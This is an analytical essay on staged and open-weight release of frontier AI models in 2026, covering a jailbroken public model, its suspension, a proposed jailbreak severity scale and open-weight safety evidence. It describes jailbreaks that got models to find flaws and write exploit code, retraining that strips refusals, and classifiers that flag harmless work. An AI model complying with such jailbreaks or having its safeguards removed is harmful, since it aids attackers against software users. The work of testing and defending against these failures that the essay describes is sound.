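Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but gave it only to organisations that maintain important software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were allowed to use it only for cybersecurity work. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to use this ability before attackers had anything similar.

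Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so the policy could not determine when to lift it. In April, Anthropic separately said it hoped to release models of this strength to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. It did not specify a test or score for meeting that condition.

The programme began with about 50 organisations and grew in early June to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told the outlet that when only 200 organisations have such a tool, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". He welcomed a public release because everyone could then search their own code for flaws.

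Boehm is right that 200 organisations are a tiny share of those that attackers can target. But the benefit extends beyond those organisations if they maintain software that millions of others use, since one repair to a browser protects all its users. The public release gave defenders less than he hoped, because Anthropic blocks the public version from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.

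OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for giving defenders a head start. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. The advantage depends on fixing flaws as well as finding them, because a flaw remains dangerous until the software's users have installed the fix. A developer could therefore end the head start once partners have fixed, say, 90% of the severe flaws they found, or on a set date if that comes first, so that one slow partner could not delay everyone else.

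### Three days of public access

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public received Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that pass risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards.

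Anthropic judged that its safeguards now met the April condition. One outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers prevented any progress on offensive tasks, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week earlier. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Boehm thought competition was part of the reason. Both could be true, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered because the release condition had no pass mark.

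On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

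By this account, the Amazon jailbreak technique unlocked routine defensive work that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution, but not the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. It calls this the safety margin, and the unlocked work fell within it.

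Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but others could repeat its comparison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

### The government's side

The government may have wanted Anthropic to fix more than one weakness. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, summarised a Wired report that officials had told Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak. Security experts replied that nobody knows how to do this, and Anthropic had said much the same at the launch. If officials did set this condition, they did not hold Anthropic to it, because they lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, without proof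 that other techniques would fail.

Officials still had reason to be cautious on 12 June. Anthropic had recently considered its models too dangerous for general use, but it had then released one, and researchers had got past the safeguards within three days. There was no agreed way to judge how serious that was, and Anthropic's review with the government and Amazon took about two weeks. Suspending a hosted model was also reversible.

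However, the suspension withdrew Mythos 5 from defenders as well as possible attackers. A selected group of US organisations got it back only after 14 days, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. An order aimed at the reported behaviour could have left most of Fable 5 in service, since it could already pass chosen kinds of request to an older model.

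### What changed before the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for official tests. It said these promises partly continued existing work and did not say that the government had required them. The promises could make a repeat less likely, because officials would know more about a model before its launch.

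The new protection meant more false alarms for users. The original classifiers had triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Anthropic could easily have measured how much more often the classifiers triggered. If about 5% of sessions trigger a classifier, a random sample of 10,000 sessions gives the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

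By November, the safeguards seemed to hinder work only slightly in at least one area. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.2, a successor, on a set of scientific research tasks, it scored 74.6%, compared with 75.3% for the same model with fewer safeguards. A small average effect can still be large for a few people, though, and a security researcher would probably notice the safeguards far more often.

Independent tests after the return supported Anthropic's confidence. In July, the safety organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

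| Stage in 2026 | Who had access | How long it lasted | Condition for widening, stated beforehand | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | About 50 organisations, later roughly 200 | Nine weeks before the public release of Fable 5 | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse | The model helped partners secure important software |
| Fable 5, from 9 June | The public | Three days | Server capacity, for inclusion in subscriptions | Classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions; one jailbreak reached the safety margin |
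| Mythos 5, from 9 June | Glasswing partners | Three days | Consultation with the US government, with no timetable | It had no reliable way to check nationality |
| Suspension, from 12 June | Nobody | 14 days for some US users of Mythos 5, 19 for Fable 5 | Government approval | Weaker models could do the same tasks |
| Fable 5, from 1 July | The public | Later versions followed | Already open to all | More harmless requests would trigger the new classifier |

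### Access for verified users

Classifiers cannot always separate attackers from defenders, because both may ask for the same thing. For example, testers hired by a company to break into its network might use the same methods as a criminal. Anthropic therefore blocks the public version of Fable 5 from most such work until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. It also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

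Trusted-access programmes try to supply the missing information by checking who the user is. In June, Penn told Axios that Anthropic was working on a more standardised programme but had no clear timeline for it (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). By November, security teams and life scientists could apply through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cybersecurity programme also covers less powerful models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

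Anthropic can lift one set of safeguards and leave the rest in place. For example, it planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but still refuse help with cyberattacks. This gives users narrower access than a single list of trusted users would, which could give virologists hacking tools they have no obvious need for.

Verification can't prevent all misuse, because a criminal may steal a trusted user's account or an employee of an approved company may misuse its access. Anthropic therefore keeps 30 days of data from its Mythos models by default to look for misuse. For customers who refuse to let a supplier keep their data, Anthropic is developing monitoring that runs on prompts and answers stored on the customers' own systems.

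OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its strongest cybersecurity models for vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it warned other users that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity as an attack. Axios reported that this could slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex might be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. For a business that runs agents overnight, such false alarms may be more disruptive than a refusal in a conversation.

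Google also limited a frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users. The model was not yet open to the public when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index in late October 2026.

### How staged access differs from a canary

Staged access starts with a small group, as a canary release does, but the developer chooses people it trusts instead of a random share of users. This greatly limits what the developer can learn about misuse.

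Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to use a model for an attack. By the rule of three, a random group of 30,000 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. A vetted group of the same size might include none, because the vetting is meant to keep them out. The absence of attempted attacks in a trial among trusted partners is therefore weak evidence that there will be none after a public release.

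The groups may also be using different products. Each stage of GPT-2's release introduced a larger model. Mythos Preview's partners had an earlier model than Fable 5, without the classifiers that the public would get. They used it for cybersecurity, which those classifiers restrict, so nobody could learn from their experience how often the classifiers would interrupt ordinary coding. Some customers tried Fable 5 before its launch, but they were not a random sample either.

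Staged access also usually lacks a control group. If Glasswing partners fix more flaws after they get Mythos, the model may be the reason, but they may also have hired more engineers or started looking harder. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it could have learned more by admitting a randomly chosen half a month earlier and comparing how many severe flaws each half fixed. It might reasonably have let operators of hospitals or power grids go first without random selection.

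A lottery would conflict with the aim of helping the most important defenders quickly. In an ordinary canary, the team keeps the first group small because those users bear a risk for everybody else. Glasswing's first users received a benefit, and Anthropic kept the group small because it feared what others would do with the model. A canary succeeds if the new version performs at least about as well as the old one, whereas a head start succeeds if defenders have repaired their software by the time attackers get similar tools.

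Anthropic could have added a real canary release on 9 June by giving Fable 5 to a random 1% of its users for a few days. This would have measured false alarms and caught common faults. It probably would not have revealed the Amazon jailbreak, because skilled testers are the most likely to find such a weakness and few of them would have been in the 1%. Such testers need separate access, preferably before the launch and with the public version's classifiers switched on.

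### A severity scale as a rollback trigger

Developers and governments also need to know when a newly found jailbreak justifies closing a stage that has already opened. Software engineers have long rated security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but in June 2026 the AI industry had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return.

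The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain.** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth.** On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** Once someone knows the technique, how much effort and skill in prompting does a working attack require?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

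Anthropic adds the scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Staff may raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick fix. This rule is useful because it stops managers who want to keep a model online from arguing a high level down, though they could still try to lower the four scores it is based on.

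Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that then led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner can find Log4Shell.

The moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but it could hide a growing danger across the industry. If another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less severe, even though attackers would have more ways to cause harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds avoid this problem by comparing new models with the tools available in 2021 or 2023. A developer would need a moving baseline for responding to incidents and a fixed one for deciding on releases.

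If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the Amazon jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and therefore rate CJS-0, which would not have justified suspending Fable 5. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the rule that ends the scoring at zero favors its own case. The scale will be more convincing when someone applies it to a jailbreak found after its publication, ideally in another company's model.

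Anthropic has said little about what it would do at each severity level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of reports. A rollback should begin before a jailbreak causes that kind of damage. A developer could commit to sending all cybersecurity requests to an older model within an hour of confirming a CJS-3 jailbreak, and to suspending the new model at CJS-4. It would restore access only after outside testers had failed to reproduce the jailbreak in a set number of attempts.

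Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with CVSS and two other systems for software flaws, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. SSVC leads the user through a series of questions to a decision, such as whether to repair the flaw immediately. A rollback trigger needs something like SSVC, because a score alone leaves managers free to argue about the response.

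It also matters who does the scoring. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that the labs listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own repair deadlines and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would at least make a dispute over severity more specific, because the tester and the developer could check whether a weaker model can do the same task. To settle the dispute, they would also need to agree in advance on an outside body whose score would decide it.

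The industry has moved some way towards a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four questions in Anthropic's draft.

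## What changes when a release cannot be undone?

A rollback trigger is useful only while the developer can still withdraw the model. To withdraw it, the developer must control every running copy and have an older version ready to replace it. The developer of a hosted model normally meets both conditions. After an open-weight release, the copies run on other people's machines. The developer can delete the files it posted, but not the copies other people have saved.

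According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and stop misuse, repair safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, choose its users or withdraw the model. It can still publish a corrected version. Users have good reason to install the correction if the fault harms them, as when an agent deletes their files, but people who benefit from a fault, such as a weak safeguard, will keep the old version.

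A developer can't recall stolen weights either, and it may not know that anyone has them. A thief will probably share them with fewer people than an open-weight release would reach, but those people are more likely to mean harm. Leaked weights can also become public. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. A developer that approves a hosted model because it can monitor users and cut them off therefore also relies on its own security. Its release criteria should require a test of that security before staff use the model, because the weights can be stolen before launch.

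### What people can do with the weights

Safety classifiers and monitors run alongside a model on the developer's servers, so they are not released with its weights. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the method could preserve its general abilities.

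Later training can also bring out abilities that the developer did not find before release. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on prompting, the tools connected to it and the systems built around it, and all of these can improve after the weights are public. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

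*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the developer's own figures, which show that further training raised the score on the hacking test ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%. Someone else with enough skill and computing power might have made similar gains using the weights already in circulation. If Z.ai had set a limit of 50% on this test, GLM-5.2 would have scored less than half the limit in June, and further training would have taken the same base model past it by August.

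### How sure a developer has to be

Suppose a hidden defect in a model causes one unit of harm a day, and the developer will tolerate an expected harm of one unit. If *p* is the probability that the model has the defect and *T* is the number of days it stays in use, the expected harm is *p* × 1 × *T*. The developer can therefore tolerate a probability of at most:

*p* = 1/*T*

If the developer withdraws a hosted model after 10 days, it can accept a 10% chance of the defect. If copies of an open-weight model stay in use for 1,000 days, the developer can accept only a 0.1% chance.

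Tests have to be much more convincing to reach the lower figure. In Kaur's illustration, each failed campaign of attacks divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine, so the first lowers the probability from 50% to 10%, which would be just enough for the hosted model. The open-weight model would need four failed campaigns in a row, because three would leave the probability at about 0.14%. The campaigns would also have to be independent, which is unlikely if the same attackers use the same tools each time.

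The limits of 10% and 0.1% depend on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the hosted model within 10 days | Nobody may notice the harm for months | 10% is too lenient; with 100 days it would be 1% |
| Harm stops when the hosted model goes offline | Users keep what the model gave them | 10% is too lenient |
| The open-weight model does the same harm every day for 1,000 days | People may move to newer models | 0.1% is too strict; if the harm halved every 100 days, the limit would be about 0.7% |
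| | People may learn to exploit the defect better | 0.1% is too lenient |
| Both kinds of release do equal harm per day | The hosted model may have more users, while the open one may have lost its safeguards | Either limit could err in either direction |
| Without this release, none of the harm would happen | Attackers may already have a similar model | Both limits are too strict; if 90% of the harm would happen anyway, 0.1% becomes 1% |
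| The harm builds up gradually | One catastrophe may happen on the first day | Withdrawal helps less, so 10% is too lenient |

Whatever the exact figures, if a release stays in use 100 times as long and the daily harm is similar, the acceptable probability is only a hundredth as high. The assumption about existing models causes most of the dispute over open weights because it could greatly relax this limit.

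### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after training a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated potential harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. But attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of the harm it could do.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training systems and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods to train the larger of the two gpt-oss models in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and a little more training was unlikely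 to change that.

For biology, the researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions to practise on. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They therefore had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them, but it still did worse than the experts.

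They compared the results with o3 because OpenAI had rated that model below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that anyone could already download.

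Cybersecurity training achieved less. The researchers used 264 hacking challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions. On harder, professional challenges, the model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and still scored below o3. In simulated networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach, and more hacking practice did not fix these weaknesses.

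The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for a rich attacker searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts would probably expose someone trying to break into a live system.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were fairly small, they used basic tools, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger. They judged the added risk small. Their results contributed to the decision to release the model but were not meant to settle it. OpenAI also considered safeguards and the ways people might cause harm.

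A criterion for an open-weight release should apply to a retrained version like this one, because attackers can make their own. But the result reflects only the training methods available in 2025. OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, whereas a year later Z.ai's more than doubled GLM's score on ExploitBench. The comparison is loose because the models and tests were different, but it suggests that a developer should keep the retrained model well below the threshold, to allow for better methods while people are still using the weights.

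### Chinese and American releases in 2026

An open-weight model may have little protection against misuse. In tests by the safety non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights when it announced the model on 14 August. It said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed stronger protection before the weights were released. But Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it may have been less surprised than its explanation suggests. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier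 case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners before Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen notes that the company had missed its announced date, so it may have extended the wait because of what it found.

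Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in separate simulations by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

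The two weeks therefore gave a few defenders a head start but did not produce safeguards that would hold after the release. Z.ai could have expected this, because people with the weights can remove refusals however long the developer works on them.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, offers its models on its own servers before publishing the weights. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights ten days later, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying that model on its first day. Moonshot promised its weights within 12 days and met the deadline. Such a period can reveal common faults while the company can still correct them, but it can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model. A promised date works as a release criterion only if the company also says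 what would postpone it.

Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Ergo had reached the general ability of Claude Fable 5, which the US government had taken offline in June over a jailbreak. Nobody could take Ergo offline in the same way. However, the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available to download for 27 days, so Ergo may have added little to what attackers could do.

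### Safeguards that survive retraining

An open-weight release would be less risky if its safeguards were hard or impossible to remove by retraining. One method is to remove dangerous material from the text a model first learns from. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering texts related to biological threats out of their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

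OpenAI had tried a milder form of filtering with gpt-oss. It removed harmful material and roughly halved several sets of biology texts, but the model still answered biology questions about as well as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. Filtering may have to be much more thorough to work. It is also less suited to preventing hacking, because the ability to find and exploit software flaws comes from the programming skill that makes a model useful.

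Other researchers have trained models to resist later changes. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that changes to the attack as small as a different random seed could defeat them. UK AISI concluded in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining approaches could reduce the risk considerably.

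A developer should count a safeguard only to the extent that it withstands skilled testers who know how it works and try to remove it. The criterion could set the testers' budget, for example $1 million of computing, and require the model to stay below the capability threshold after they have spent it.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits. Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work. UK AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own staff, is possible only with the weights. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper, which helps attackers as well as defenders. One of the institute's long simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

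Open-weight releases also allow more companies to compete. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own machines. Organisations that Anthropic would never select for a trusted-access programme can also use an open-weight model to check their own code for security flaws.

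Supporters also argue that a release adds little risk if people can already get a similar model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries as a sign that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be kept from malicious users. If so, restricting one company's model mainly inconveniences its customers.

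Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further in early October. GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible effect, and Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument, but nervously, and thought "fine" might not describe the cost of making software safe again. Lambert also pointed out that an attacker needs more than a flaw. To use one Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal first has to get users to visit a prepared website.

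Lambert makes a good point that many steps lie between a flaw and real damage, but the evidence covers only a short time. When Lambert wrote the second article, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 63 days, which is about 6% of their period of use if people use them for 1,000 days. The disclosures are also hard to attribute, because researchers and criminals can find flaws with either open or closed models.

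How much risk a release adds depends on what attackers can already get. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss partly with a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, on the assumption that a determined attacker could get similar help by jailbreaking the public version. That assumption was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker for Fable 5, whose safeguards later withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Attackers don't get the full ability of a well-protected hosted model, so a developer can't assume that releasing an equally capable open-weight model adds no risk.

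The better comparison is with the strongest open-weight model already available, after retraining. By that measure, Ergo's case for release was much stronger than GLM-5.3's, because GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any open-weight model then available. Because this baseline moves with each release, small increases can add up. If each of ten releases made attackers 5% more effective than the last, the tenth would leave them 63% more effective than they were before the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

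### What the gap means for a staged release

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. The research group Epoch AI also tracks general ability, and its researcher Alexander Barry looked separately at hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking.

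| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days when its weights came out, 177 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About six months |
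| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About four months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Four months on short tasks, nearly seven in simulated networks |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |

Even four months can make a large difference. Epoch AI equates its average gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But keeping a dangerous hosted model from the public gives defenders only a temporary advantage, which shrinks when an open-weight model catches up. Defenders who get access before the public may have somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because Raschka starts counting only when a closed model becomes publicly available. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

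The partners also have to get their fixes to users in time, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. If a developer ends the partners' head start once they have fixed a set share of flaws, it should count a flaw as fixed only when most users have the update.

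An open-weight developer could promise in its release criteria to withhold a model's weights until closed models with equal hacking ability have been public for six months. By Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 would probably have met this condition with little or no delay. GLM-5.2 would have met it in UK AISI's simulated networks, but missed it by about two months on the institute's short tasks. The developer would therefore have to choose the test in advance. It should also limit how dangerous a model can be, whatever closed models can already do, since six months of warning may not be enough to prepare for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

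### What remains after a hosted model is withdrawn

A developer can switch off a hosted model, but it can't take back the information people have already obtained from it. An attacker may have saved a working exploit, which remains useful until the flaw is repaired everywhere. A chemist who has learned how to avoid a mistake will keep that knowledge. If 1% of the daily harm in the earlier calculation continued for 990 days after the withdrawal, the total harm would rise from 10 units to 19.9, and the tolerable probability of the defect would fall from 10% to about 5%.

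Other developers can also train their models on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers paid less than $500 to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and used them to train a small model called Alpaca. OpenAI shut text-davinci-003 down in January 2024, but the examples remain available, as do models that other people trained on them. If a withdrawn model had a subtle fault, its answers could pass it on to models trained on them. Fable 5's classifier against copying may reduce the problem, but it can't undo copying that succeeds.

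Users may also object when a developer withdraws a model they like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users said they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after two weeks' notice, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The August removal was a planned replacement rather than an emergency measure. OpenAI had earlier rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in about a day, but that returned people to a previous version of the same model, which is easier to accept than losing the model altogether.

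A developer can prepare for such resistance by telling users at launch what would lead it to withdraw the model, and by keeping the previous model available. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, its admirers could have kept using it indefinitely. UK AISI counts this permanence as a benefit of open-weight models, because people can build on them without worrying that the provider will change or retire them.

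## What makes a lab keep to criteria it wrote itself?

An error budget binds a software team because two groups with different interests have agreed to it. The developers want to release, and the site reliability engineers have to deal with the failures. Somebody above both groups can settle disputes, such as the chief technology officer in Thurgood's example policy.

Some staff at a frontier lab want to launch and others worry about the launch, but the chief executive who decides between them also has to answer to investors. The people who would suffer most from a severe failure have not agreed to anything, and rivals gain from any delay. Either someone outside the company has to enforce its criteria, or the company has to bind itself. Anthropic made the best-known attempt to bind itself, but it withdrew the central promise in February 2026.

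### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety rules (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but it promises to delay only in two narrow situations that depend on its competitors.

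Anthropic kept its existing protections when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the change affects future safeguards. The old policy would have required security strong enough to stop hackers working for a foreign state from stealing a more dangerous model. The new one only recommends this to the industry as a whole.

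In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it grades its own progress. One goal is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The company says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

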